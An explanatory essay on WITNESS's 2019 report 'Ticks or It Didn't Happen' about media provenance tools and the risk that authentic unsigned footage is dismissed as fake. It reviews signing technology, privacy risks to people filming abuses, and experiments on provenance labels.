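# "Ticks or It Didn't Happen": the risk that authentic media without a provenance mark is dismissed as fake

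## What did the 2019 report examine, and what does signing a video prove?

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has helped people use video against abuses since 1992, published *Ticks or it didn't happen* in December 2019. In the report, Gabi Ivens and Sam Gregory examined tools that attach a mark of authenticity to photographs, video and sound recordings. They asked what would follow if these tools spread from a few specialist apps into phones, social media platforms, newsrooms and courts. They mainly feared that audiences who came to expect the mark might stop believing genuine recordings without it. Many people who film abuses by police and soldiers cannot produce the mark, or dare not.

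"Tick" is British English for a checkmark. The title plays on "pics or it didn't happen", a common demand on the internet for photographic evidence, and suggests a future in which people no longer accept a picture alone as proof.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from, how it was made and how it later changed. WITNESS uses the term "authenticity infrastructure" for the devices, software, standards and platform features that record and display provenance at scale. A "verified-at-capture" or "controlled-capture" tool is an app or device that starts this record at the moment of filming.

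### Why WITNESS wrote it

WITNESS had promoted this technology for years before it studied the dangers. In January 2012 Guardian Project, a group that writes software for activists' phones, announced that it was building an app called InformaCam with WITNESS and the International Bar Association. In *Introducing InformaCam*, harlo (2012) described how the app would collect GPS coordinates, compass bearing, light readings and the identities of nearby phone masts, and sign all of it with the user's key. It would make two copies of the picture, a full one encrypted for a trusted recipient and a stripped one for public posting. The three groups hoped courts would accept the images. The app came out in late 2013, and a few months later Gregory (2014) reported that WITNESS was talking to phone manufacturers, online services and app developers about adopting the metadata standard behind it.

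Ivens and Gregory write that InformaCam is "now known as ProofMode", which simplifies the history a little. In *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”*, Guardian Project developer n8fr8 (2017) called ProofMode a light "reboot" of CameraV, an app related to InformaCam. The older software was complex, used an unfamiliar data format, and required people to remember to open it in a crisis, whereas ProofMode ran in the background all the time.

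Deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with machine learning, then widened the market for such tools. On 11 June 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard project on misinformation, brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss responses. WITNESS's summary of that day, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), first recommends studying how best to track media from capture to sharing, with few barriers to entry and little risk to vulnerable creators. WITNESS agreed to lead that study. Participants also raised what became the later report's central worry, a "ratchet effect" in which adoption of a tracking system by some people raises the standard of proof for everybody, including those who cannot safely identify themselves. They asked how to handle content from outside such a system without causing this effect. They also remarked that proving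 a video fake had been easier than proving one real.

Ivens did the work during a ten-month fellowship funded by the Ford and Mozilla foundations, and Gregory was WITNESS's programme director. They held 21 in-depth interviews and reviewed seven tools. Companies made Amber, Serelay and Truepic, and WITNESS groups these with eWitness, a City University of New York project. ProofMode and Tella were open-source apps for activists and journalists. eyeWitness to Atrocities collected footage for war crimes cases.

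That choice of interviewees gave Ivens and Gregory good information about how the tools work but much less about the people they were worried about. The acknowledgements name eighteen interviewees, at least nine of whom had founded, worked for or advised one of the seven tools. Hany Farid, a forensics expert quoted repeatedly in the report, sat on Truepic's board of advisers, as an endnote discloses. None of the interviewees is listed as a person who films under threat. The report's account of Yemeni activists' fears, for instance, comes from Tella's founder. Ivens and Gregory also ran no experiments on viewers, so their claims about belief were forecasts, which they supported with other people's research on warning labels and with the troubles of Twitter's blue tick.

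### From the camera to the check

Suppose a woman films police beating a man at a protest, and her phone is running the version of ProofMode that n8fr8 described in 2017. The app has already generated a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that she can give to anyone.

When she stops recording, the phone saves the video and the app logs the phone's position, altitude, language and hardware type, along with nearby wifi and mobile networks. The app stores this metadata in a separate file, which leaves the video unchanged.

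Next the app computes a hash of the video. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. ProofMode uses SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits. If v is the video and H the function, the hash is h = H(v). The same file always gives the same h, but changing one pixel gives an h that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. Nobody can rebuild the video from its hash, because a video holds vastly more information than 256 bits and countless possible files share each hash. Ivens and Gregory are therefore mistaken to suggest that a quantum computer might do so. Quantum computers threaten some widely used kinds of signature much more directly.

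The app then signs the hash h by combining it with the private key to produce a value s. Anyone who has the public key can test whether s fits h, but nobody can feasibly make an s that passes without the private key. ProofMode signs the metadata as well as the video, and because the hash is stored with the metadata, a forger cannot attach her location and time to another clip without detection. Guardian Project also added a check from outside the phone. According to WITNESS's *Why Proof?* (2017), Google's servers would sign a statement of which version of the app was running and whether anyone had modified the device, along with a timestamp for the hash.

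Months later she sends the video, the metadata, the signatures and her public key to a journalist, whose software hashes the video again and tests the signatures. A match means that neither the video nor the metadata has changed since somebody signed them with that key. The journalist still has to check whether the details are plausible, such as whether the phone masts fit the GPS position and whether the times make sense. Newer versions of the tool automate part of this. In the software's online documentation, docs.rs' *proofmode 0.8.2*, the check for intact files and signatures comes first, followed by checks that related files agree and that their times are consistent.

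The result is strong but narrow, because the key belongs to an installation of an app. The journalist needs some other reason to connect it with a particular woman, such as a meeting or a run of earlier videos with the same key. eyeWitness to Atrocities avoids this problem by storing the footage on its own servers and vouching for it afterwards. Without knowing who filmed, its staff can show a court matching hashes and a chain of custody, which is the record of who has held the file. Investigators used the app on missions for a case in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a military tribunal convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity in September 2018. The trial was the first in the country to use video as evidence.

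A failed match is harder to interpret than a successful one. Most social media platforms compress uploaded videos and strip out their metadata, so a copy from a platform has a different SHA-256 hash from the original even if nobody has tampered with it. Developers have partial remedies. Perceptual hashing compares what frames look like and tolerates small differences, but it loses the exactness that made the hash useful. Amber hashes each segment of a recording separately and links it to the parent file, so somebody can release fifteen minutes from a day of CCTV and a viewer can still confirm that nobody altered those minutes.

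### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if a video passes every test, the beating it shows may have been staged with actors on a real street. The app records light and sound faithfully, but it cannot detect whether the event was staged.

The caption may also be false, which matters more in practice. Ivens and Gregory report that the most common falsified content WITNESS meets in its verification work is genuine video in a false context. Their example is a picture of a flooded McDonald's that went viral after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but came from a 2009 art installation. A tick would have correctly marked the picture as real, but it would also have made the false context more believable. Signed metadata could have exposed the false context by showing the 2009 date, but only if the date had stayed with the picture and people had looked at it. A tick alone loses most of that benefit because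 it doesn't show the date or place. The same limit applies to C2PA, a later industry provenance standard. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the standard's purpose is not to fact-check what an image contains.

A signing app also depends on the device, because it signs whatever data it gets from the camera and sensors, and people can deceive both. Someone can point the phone at a screen playing a fake video, feed it a false location, or tamper with the data between the camera's sensor and the software. Developers respond with cross-checks and detectors for flat surfaces, and several wanted to move signing into the hardware, closer to the sensor. Ivens and Gregory treat this as an endless contest, and their tenth dilemma largely lists the ways it can go wrong.

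Forensic analysis, which looks for traces of tampering in the image itself, does not settle whether an image is authentic either. Farid and another specialist, Neal Krawetz, publicly disagreed about whether the World Press Photo winner of 2012 was a composite. If experts find no trace of forgery, the image may still be a well-made fake. There is also no agreed line between editing and faking. Blurring the background behind a coffee cup changes the pixels, but hardly anyone would call the result a fake. Ivens and Gregory commend Truepic for linking from each verified image to a page on the technology's limitations, and it seems reasonable to ask the same of similar tools.

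Several of the tools add a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store and that is very hard to rewrite. ProofMode sends hashes to OpenTimestamps, a service that records them on the Bitcoin ledger. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* calls the result a "proof of existence", meaning that the file existed by the time of the entry. The file may be much older, and a fake gets the same entry as a genuine recording. Ivens and Gregory compare the ledger to a wax seal, which can show that nobody has opened a letter since it was sealed, even if the letter is full of lies. They also doubt that most developers need a blockchain, since a company like Google can supply timestamps for a fraction of the cost. Somebody also still governs the ledger, and after a hacker drained an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, the organisation behind Ethereum rolled back a record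 that was supposed to be permanent.

### The fourteen dilemmas

Only part of the report covers the limits of signing. Most of the dilemmas it describes would remain even if the cryptography were perfect. The grouping below doesn't follow WITNESS's numbering.

| Group | No. | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | 1 | People who cannot or will not sign their media may lose credibility. |
| | 2 | Data that authenticate a video can help someone trace the person who filmed it. |
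| | 3 | Signing strengthens some activists' voices, while fear of surveillance silences others. |
| | 6 | The tools work worst where phones, GPS and connections are poor. |
| | 12 | Owners of old or unusual phones may be unable to sign. |
| | 13 | Tools flag or refuse phones whose owners have removed the maker's restrictions. |
| How audiences and institutions react | 4 | Viewers may take a tick for an endorsement, or stop checking for themselves. |
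| | 5 | Courts may come to expect forensic proof that poorer parties cannot afford. |
| | 7 | Newsrooms may avoid unsigned footage, and small outlets may fall behind. |
| | 8 | Platforms may impose their own checks and rank unsigned posts lower. |
| How the technology fails | 9 | Whoever stores the data may lose it, leak it or have to surrender it. |
| | 10 | Signing and forensics are immature, and determined people can fool them. |
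| | 11 | Outsiders may be unable to read or appeal a system's verdict. |
| | 14 | A blockchain preserves a record without making its content true. |

### Writing before adoption

Almost none of this had happened at scale in 2019, and "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" was deliberately timed for that early stage. Its reasoning comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Signing fits this pattern well. Once a phone maker has built one company's method into its hardware, switching takes years and a lot of money, and newsrooms and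 courts will have formed habits around that method.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect. One was to keep options open, so that a society does not depend on a single technology. Ivens and Gregory cite only the dilemma, but their position is close to that remedy. They thought the tools valuable to activists who wanted to use them, but asked that a tick be "a signal rather than *the* signal" of trust, and that people be free to opt in or out "without prejudice". Part of their case for going slowly was that deepfakes were then a problem "that does not yet exist", but the argument about lock-in does not depend on that premise.

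The toolmakers interviewed for "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" mostly agreed with Ivens and Gregory. According to the report, none wanted a standard that would make viewers distrust everyone who skipped a step, though their products' slogans ("a truth layer for video", "fake video solved") suggested the opposite. But developers could deliver only half of what Ivens and Gregory wanted. They can put an off switch in an app, but whether a person is penalized for using it depends on viewers, editors and judges.

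## Who cannot, or dare not, produce a tick?

Two groups of people would have authentic footage dismissed because it lacks a provenance mark. Some have phones that cannot sign what they film, or film in places where signing works badly. Others have phones that can sign, but signing would put them or someone else in danger. Cheaper and better devices help people with unsuitable phones but do much less for people in danger, who may be worse off if the provenance record is harder to remove.

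### Phones that cannot sign

The tools that WITNESS reviewed in 2019 worked properly only on a fairly new smartphone with GPS, an internet connection and an operating system that the tool could check. Most worked only in English. Many also capped video length, with limits ranging from 20 seconds to 15 minutes.

Some of these requirements excluded people only partly. Most of the tools could create a signature offline, so someone filming in a remote village could still sign the footage, though without supporting evidence about time and place. Old phones were a harder problem, because a developer cannot be sure they are secure enough. Truepic put a yellow warning on media from devices that looked doubtful. Serelay, however, supported six-year-old phones, and its chief executive said start-ups tended to build for expensive devices first. Some of the exclusion therefore came from commercial priorities,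 which companies could change.

Signing apps also have difficulty with phones freed from the maker's restrictions, known as "rooted" (Android) or "jailbroken" (iPhone). Ivens and Gregory compare these apps with Pokémon GO, a 2016 game in which players hunt for creatures at real locations. Some players rooted their phones to fake their GPS position and advance with little effort. The developers made the game crash on rooted phones, which also locked out honest players who had rooted theirs for other reasons. Signing apps rely on GPS too, and ProofMode used the same Google service as the game to inspect the phone. But people in countries such as China and Myanmar modify their phones to get around censorship, so a strict check would exclude some of the people whose footage matters most.

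The report's strongest example of unequal access is the police. Amber worked mainly with American law enforcement, building its signing system into officers' body cameras. If an officer and a protester film the same confrontation, the officer's video may come with a cryptographic record and the protester's may not. WITNESS writes that the protester "would not have access to the same technology". That is slightly overstated, since anyone with a suitable Android phone could install ProofMode for free. The more important difference is that a police department buys the system and switches it on for its officers, while a protester has to have heard of an app beforehand. The example was partly a forecast, since the security researcher Josh Mitchell had not seen a single digitally signed video file when he tested body cameras from five companies in 2018.

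### Reasons not to sign

In 2017 US authorities arrested Reality Winner on suspicion of leaking information about Russian interference in the 2016 election to The Intercept, a news site. According to WITNESS, one of the clues that led to her was a pattern of tiny yellow dots on the leaked pages. Most colour laser printers add such dots to everything they print, and investigators can read them to identify the machine. They could use a signature on a video in the same way. Kalev Leetaru, a Forbes columnist quoted in the report, imagined a secret recording of a politician taking a bribe, with a signature that a prosecutor could use to convict the politician but a corrupt police officer could also use to find whoever filmed it.

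This danger remains even if someone signs only their harmless videos. Every camera sensor has small irregularities that leave a faint pattern in its pictures. With enough pictures from one phone, an analyst can match an anonymous, unsigned video to a signed one that carries a time and place.

Anyone who stores the footage adds another risk. A court can order a company to hand it over, hackers can steal it, and the business can change. Izitru, an early image authentication service, eventually licensed its technology to DARPA, the US military's research agency, for $500,000. It gave its users two months' warning so they could delete their data.

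Soldiers may also search the phone at a checkpoint. Some of the apps can be disguised as a calculator or a weather app, but a thorough search will still find them. A project for Arabic speakers advised Truepic users to delete the app before reaching a checkpoint and to recover their pictures afterwards by logging in again. That works only because the company keeps the pictures on its servers, which exposes the user to a different danger.

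The Tella app could once add metadata to pictures from the phone's ordinary camera, which helped people who forgot to open Tella in a crisis. But it stored that metadata unencrypted, where anyone holding the phone could read it, and Tella withdrew the feature after partner organisations objected. Metadata would have made footage from human rights advocates in Yemen easier to believe, but they were so afraid it would identify and locate them that, as Tella's founder told WITNESS, they "turned that off completely".

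### The ratchet effect as an argument

WITNESS does not set out the ratchet effect as a formal argument, but its reasoning needs roughly four premises:

1. Enough people and institutions adopt signing that audiences come to expect it.
2. Audiences then count a missing signature against a video, instead of treating it as no information.
3. People who film abuses by the state are less able or less willing to sign than most other people.
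4. They cannot easily make up the lost credibility in another way, for instance with an established reputation or an expert witness.

It follows that these people lose credibility even though nothing about their footage has changed.

The second premise can hold even if viewers reason well. Suppose 80 of every 100 videos on some subject are genuine, 20 are fake, and none are signed. An unsigned video then has an 80% chance of being genuine. Now suppose 90% of the genuine videos are signed and none of the fakes are. Only 8 genuine videos remain unsigned, alongside 20 fakes, so an unsigned video's chance of being genuine drops to 8 in 28, or about 29%.

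But that figure doesn't apply everywhere. In a town where only 5% of people can safely sign, 76 of the 80 genuine videos would be unsigned. If fakes are as common there as elsewhere, an unsigned video from the town has a 76 in 96 chance of being genuine, or about 79%, almost the same as before anyone signed. It is unfair to judge people in that town by the habits of people elsewhere. To avoid this, a viewer needs to know roughly where the video comes from and how risky signing is there, but a frightened person may be hiding those details.

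### The case for signing anyway

The report also gives a counterexample in Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian who posted videos to some 25,000 Twitter followers. Critics accused him of lying about where he was, and he started using Truepic. In one video he asked President Trump, in English, to send international observers to protect civilians in Idlib province. He posted it with a link to Truepic's verification page. According to WITNESS, Al Jazeera and other large news organisations then trusted the video and shared it.

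Najem's critics doubted him when hardly anybody signed videos, so holding the technology back would not have protected him. The tool suited his problem unusually well because the dispute was about his location. He was also already speaking in public under his own name, so he gave up less by signing than an anonymous witness would have. His case alone cannot show how much the verification page helped compared with the appeal itself. The case fits the ratchet argument in one respect, since Najem began signing because people did not believe his unsigned videos. In November 2019, as "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" was going through final design, Truepic announced that it would stop supporting its free version.

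### What safety costs in proof

Developers had already tried to make signing safer and more widely usable. Most of their remedies remove or weaken some information, often the information a sceptical viewer would most want to check.

| Remedy | Example in 2019 | Cost in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optional location | Truepic users could share their position to within 65 metres, share only the city, or share nothing. | The record cannot answer an accusation about place, such as the one against Najem. |
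| Pseudonyms | Some tools required no sign-in, or accepted a false email address. | Nobody can question the person who filmed or judge their motives. |
| Offline signing | ProofMode signs without a connection and can send the metadata by text message. | Until a message leaves the phone, the only evidence of the time is the phone's own clock. |
| Flagging rooted phones | Truepic and Serelay accepted the video but warned viewers about the device. | The time and place may be false, and the warning doesn't explain why the owner modified the phone. |
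| Collecting less | Truepic did not record a fingerprint of the device. | Very little, because the fingerprint added little to the proof. |

WITNESS also suggested a form of escrow. A company would state publicly that verification data exist for a video, and the person who filmed it would decide who could see the data. Viewers would then have to trust the company instead of checking for themselves.

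Optional features help only if people use them correctly under stress. Hany Farid compared secure recording to a camera's flash, which users can turn on or off. Ivens and Gregory replied that anyone can see whether a flash has fired, and that forgetting it does little harm. With location recording, the police may arrive before someone notices they left it on by mistake.

### Phones and cameras that sign in 2026

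Signing has since moved from specialist apps into ordinary cameras. Google (2025) announced that its Pixel 10 phones would support Content Credentials, the public name for provenance records made to the C2PA standard. The phones sign with their own processor and security chip, and Google says the camera app attaches credentials to every JPEG photo it takes. In May 2026 Google announced credentials for video on the Pixel 10 and the older Pixel 8 and 9 (Jetstream, 2026).

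In August 2025, some Leica cameras signed pictures out of the box, but Nikon and Sony offered the feature only to news agencies, according to neogeoq's *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025). A freelance photographer could own the same Nikon or Sony camera as an agency photographer and be unable to sign pictures with it.

Automatic signing solves two of the problems from 2019. Nobody has to remember to use a special app in an emergency, and a soldier learns nothing from finding a camera app that every Pixel owner has. The standard display doesn't name the owner either. According to a Google help page, it shows viewers of an ordinary Pixel 10 photo that a camera captured it and which company signed the information.

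For everybody else, though, automatic signing makes the first premise of the ratchet argument more plausible. Google wants to separate media that comes with verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't. Media from phones that cannot sign will fall into the second group, whether or not the people who made it have anything to hide. WITNESS predicted in March 2025 that a significant portion of online content would always lack traceable provenance.

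The technical framework can reinforce this divide. The World Privacy Forum found in September 2025 that missing C2PA metadata can count against a picture when software assesses trust. If a photographer uses a camera or editing program that does not support the standard, the chain of records weakens or breaks, and a break signals possible untrusted changes. The break does not show whether the picture is fake, but a hurried editor may assume that it is.

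### New ways to identify the person filming

The newer technology also has drawbacks for people who dare not sign. C2PA lets users delete some sensitive data from a record, including location, but World Privacy Forum found that they cannot delete every kind and that a deletion may not be final. C2PA's designers encourage companies to keep a second copy of the record elsewhere, in case a social media platform strips the provenance from a file, and to link the picture to that copy with a watermark or a fingerprint of the image. That link may lead a stranger to an older copy that still contains what the user deleted.

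In January 2024 C2PA removed identified people from its core specification, so that its records would refer only to hardware and software. A month later the Creator Assertions Working Group formed, partly to develop a separate way to attach identities to C2PA records. Many artists and news organisations want that option so that they get credit for their work.

Provenance tools built for people who want credit can expose people who don't want it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS launched in Geneva in July 2026, treats this as a central concern. Jacobo Castellanos was the lead author and about thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). The Surveillance Risk report presents seven scenarios and three routes to harm: governments misuse regulation, someone captures the system's architecture, or companies implement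 the standard badly.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA software. By default, the software attaches her account details, including the name she entered when she installed it, to every file she exports. Unlike the Yemeni advocates, she doesn't know she can turn this off, because the setting is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

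The war-zone scenario is more worrying, because the people in it take every sensible precaution. A human rights organisation leaves its name off footage of war crimes to protect its staff, but the credentials still identify the software that produced them. In safer regions, the organisation has used the same software to publish signed videos under its own name. A hostile government compares the two sets of records and, because very few groups in the war zone use that software, can link the footage to the organisation without breaking any encryption.

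Signing and checking can also leave traces. A device may contact an outside server to get a timestamp or confirm a certificate, and that server can log the device, place and time. Some ways of checking a picture create a similar log about the viewer. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* describes a different kind of exclusion, in a scenario where someone is refused a role in verifying content because a government dislikes their views.

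All of these people are fictional, so the scenarios can show how a government might trace someone but not how often it happens. They can still help test proposed remedies. In its comments on the European Union's draft code for marking AI-generated content, WITNESS (2026) asked that provenance data contain no personally identifiable information by default. That rule would have protected the filmmaker but not the organisation in the war zone, whose records already contained no names.

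In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers ways to protect signers' privacy, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a court could then force it to do so. This arrangement would hide her among the agency's other photographers, and the more of them there are, the safer she is. A passer-by who films the same abuse on a phone has no agency to vouch for them and no colleagues to hide among.

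## Does a missing tick make people doubt authentic media?

As more authentic videos carry signatures, an unsigned video becomes less likely to be authentic. The size of this drop in likelihood also depends on how many fakes carry signatures.

Let a be the share of all videos that are authentic, s the share of authentic videos with a signature, and f the share of fakes with one. The chance that an unsigned video is authentic is then:

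a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

This example uses 100 imaginary videos, 70 authentic and 30 fake. The first two rows assume that no fake carries a signature, and the last two allow for staged or refilmed scenes that carry one.

| Authentic videos signed | Fakes signed | Chance an unsigned video is authentic | Chance a signed video is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 63 in 93 (68%) | 100% |
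| 90% | 0% | 7 in 37 (19%) | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 7 in 22 (32%) | 63 in 78 (81%) |
| 90% | 90% | 7 in 10 (70%) | 63 in 90 (70%) |

In the last row, signatures do not help distinguish authentic videos from fakes, so an unsigned video is no less credible for lacking one. The better signatures distinguish the two, as toolmakers want them to, the more a missing signature counts against a video. Improving the tools therefore makes authentic videos from people who cannot use them less credible.

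None of the rows fits a witness who could not have signed her video, because it would be unsigned whether it was authentic or fake. If fakes are as common among videos like hers as elsewhere, the right figure for her video is still 70%, but a viewer who uses the second row gets 19%.

Whether real viewers make this mistake is a question for experiments, and most of the relevant ones tested something slightly different.

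### Warnings on headlines

In 2019, WITNESS cited as evidence a "spillover effect" found in what it called a 2017 study by Dartmouth University. The conclusion it quotes comes from *Real Solutions for Fake News*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), who ran their experiment in May 2017. They recruited 2,994 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed most of them nine headlines about American politics, six of them false. Some people first read a general warning about misleading articles, and some saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of the six false headlines.

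The general warning lowered the perceived accuracy of true headlines by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and that of false headlines by 0.08 points, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The tags worked better. "Disputed" lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines it marked by 0.24 points and "Rated false" by 0.34, and neither measurably affected unmarked headlines, true or false.

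WITNESS wrote that the warnings had primed people to distrust any article they saw. Clayton and colleagues offered priming only as one possible explanation, and the effect was small. More importantly, no headline in the experiment carried a provenance mark. The result supports a worry about general alarm, since people who had just read about misleading articles became a little warier of accurate ones. But the tags are a closer parallel to a world where only some media have ticks, and the experiment found no spillover from the tags to untagged headlines, although it could have missed a very small one.

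### When the label marks the fake

Labels on AI-generated images can instead make unlabelled images more believable. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts in April 2025. Six contained real news photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

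Both labels lowered belief in the images they marked by about 0.09. After people had seen a label, their belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019. The rise was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, which could be due to chance), but the study was too small to establish that the two rises differ.

The rise is far smaller than the proportions of real images would justify. Six of the twelve images were real, as were six of the nine unlabelled ones, so the share of real images was 17 percentage points higher among the unlabelled images (67%) than in the full set (50%). Participants did not know these proportions, and a rating is not quite a probability, but the gap suggests that people draw only weak conclusions from a missing label. If they treat missing ticks the same way, the penalty for unsigned footage would be much smaller than the 19% in the table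 implies.

Another German user study of AI labels, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found that people believed true claims less when a labelled AI image illustrated them. They seemed to take the label as a sign of misinformation. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *AI Labels in Practice*, which summarises the work, participants also became more confident in claims that came with real photographs taken out of context. The second finding is a problem because WITNESS had named genuine footage in a false context as the most common kind of falsified content it encountered.

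Whether these findings make the ratchet effect less likely depends on what the label marks. Viewers who see warnings on fakes can assume that an unmarked image passed a check, but if they see ticks on authentic images instead, they may assume it failed one. Both kinds of mark are spreading. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and camera makers are adding signatures to real pictures.

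The headline experiments that first identified the "implied truth effect" also tested warnings and verification marks together. In one experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. When only some false headlines carried warnings, people were more willing to share the unmarked ones. When some true headlines also carried a verification mark, people became slightly less willing to share the unmarked ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention verification marks as a possible way to reduce misplaced trust in unlabelled fakes. For a witness with unsigned footage, though, the same result is a small-scale version of the ratchet effect. It is probably the closest experimental parallel to what WITNESS feared, although the experiment measured willingness to share rather than belief, and used text instead of video.

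Explaining the system to viewers may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which the implied truth effect persisted when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered participants' trust in it only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. Suspicion of unsigned video may likewise depend on how common viewers think fakes are.

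### Experiments with Content Credentials

Two large experiments have tested displays based on the C2PA standard. The earlier one, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), had 595 participants in the United States and Britain. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, one of the companies behind the standard. Participants rated nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with a small icon added to each post. The icon opened a record of where the image came from and how it had been edited.

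About half the participants saw only normal records. The rest saw some records marked "incomplete" or "invalid". Under the standard, "incomplete" can simply mean that someone edited the file in software that does not support C2PA, while "invalid" means that someone tampered with the record. Participants got no explanation of these labels, because platforms rarely explain new ones.

When every post in the feed had a normal record, trust in the honest posts rose by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Flawed records lowered trust in authentic articles by much more than this. People who saw an authentic news article with an incomplete record lowered their trust in it by 0.48 points more than people who saw the same article with a normal record. An invalid record on another authentic article lowered trust by 1.13 points. The "incomplete" flag made no measurable difference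 to trust in a doctored picture, perhaps because its record already showed that someone had combined several images.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to people confusing the credibility of a record with the credibility of the picture. One participant wanted the interface to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". People who confuse the two could plausibly make the same mistake about a picture with no record at all.

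However, the experiment did not test that case, because every post in the second round carried an icon. An "incomplete" flag is also easier to notice than a missing icon. A couple of participants said they would have missed the icon if the researchers had not pointed it out beforehand, and people who overlook an icon are unlikely to notice when it is missing. Rating the same posts twice, with a new feature added in between, may also have encouraged people to change their answers.

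The later experiment did include pictures without any mark. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw previews of six news articles from two outlets, one with high public trust and one with low. The pictures had either no label, the Content Credentials logo alone, a label with details such as the photographer, date and place, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified the picture.

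The bare logo raised the perceived credibility of an outlet's images by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no label. The label with details raised it by 0.54 points and the full panel by 0.77. Trust in the outlet rose by 0.13, 0.29 and 0.50 points respectively, although in the United States the logo alone brought no gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from details that people in danger have to withhold. A photographer who signs her photos but hides her name and location would presumably see a gain closer to the logo's small one.

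This experiment shows that people trust unlabelled pictures less than labelled ones. It doesn't show whether seeing labels lowered trust in unlabelled pictures, because labels could create the same gap just by raising trust in the pictures that have them. This distinction matters less to WITNESS's argument than it may seem, because an unsigned video that viewers believe as much as they did in 2019 can still be passed over for a signed one when an editor or a judge has to choose between them.

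The pictures were stock or editorial images, mostly for articles about finance and economics, and they appeared under the names of established outlets such as the BBC and The Sun. None of these studies tested footage from marginalised creators, or from unknown witnesses whose word was the main reason to believe it. Viewers who already trust an outlet have little need for a tick. A missing tick might matter more for an anonymous video, which has no known outlet to vouch for it, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

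### Calling real evidence fake

People already mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones, with or without a provenance system. Adena and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a wire-service photograph or a similar AI image. Some photographs had a credit line and some AI images had a label. Many participants who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. They were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet well. Labels did little to correct mistaken guesses. The experiment did not assign these beliefs, so some of the gap may come from people who already disliked the outlet and were readier to suspect its photograph.

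Such doubts create what scholars call the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) describe how hard it can be to disprove such a claim. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. Detection tools eventually exposed it through an invisible watermark that some AI generators embed. A few days later, McConnell's office released an authentic photograph to end the speculation. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine.

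Schellmann and Kshirsagar do not say whether the authentic photograph carried credentials, or whether anyone rejected it for lacking them, so the case is not evidence that a missing tick makes people doubt authentic media. It does show why people want ticks. Finding a watermark can expose some fakes, but failing to find one proves little. A signature from the camera would have given the senator's office some positive evidence that the photograph was authentic. Once such signatures are common, a liar can also cast doubt on any video without one by asking why it is missing.

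By 2019, courts had already heard doubts about pictures that lacked metadata. In the dispute between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard (whom WITNESS calls "Amber Rudd"), Depp denied Heard's allegations of abuse, and his lawyer objected that pictures supposedly showing damage from a fight contained "no metadata" to confirm their date. Metadata often disappears for ordinary reasons, such as posting a picture online, so its absence was weak evidence of forgery. The example doesn't show that a court accepted the lawyer's argument.

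WITNESS also worried about jurors. According to the legal scholar Mark Godsey, viewers of crime dramas may expect forensic evidence in every case, hold its absence against the prosecution, and give it too much weight when the prosecution does produce it. Both tendencies could hurt a protester in the same trial if the police had signed body-camera footage and the protester had only an unsigned phone video.

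In 2019, American courts' rules on digital evidence were "surprisingly lax", according to Hany Farid, and the researcher Tara Vassefi found that lawyers rarely had genuine disputes about whether such evidence was authentic. The United States had amended its rules so that a certificate could replace a live witness, but few lawyers used the option. If courts tightened their standards, a party whose media had no signature would need an expensive expert or a witness willing to testify, and a criminal defendant may have good reasons to stay silent.

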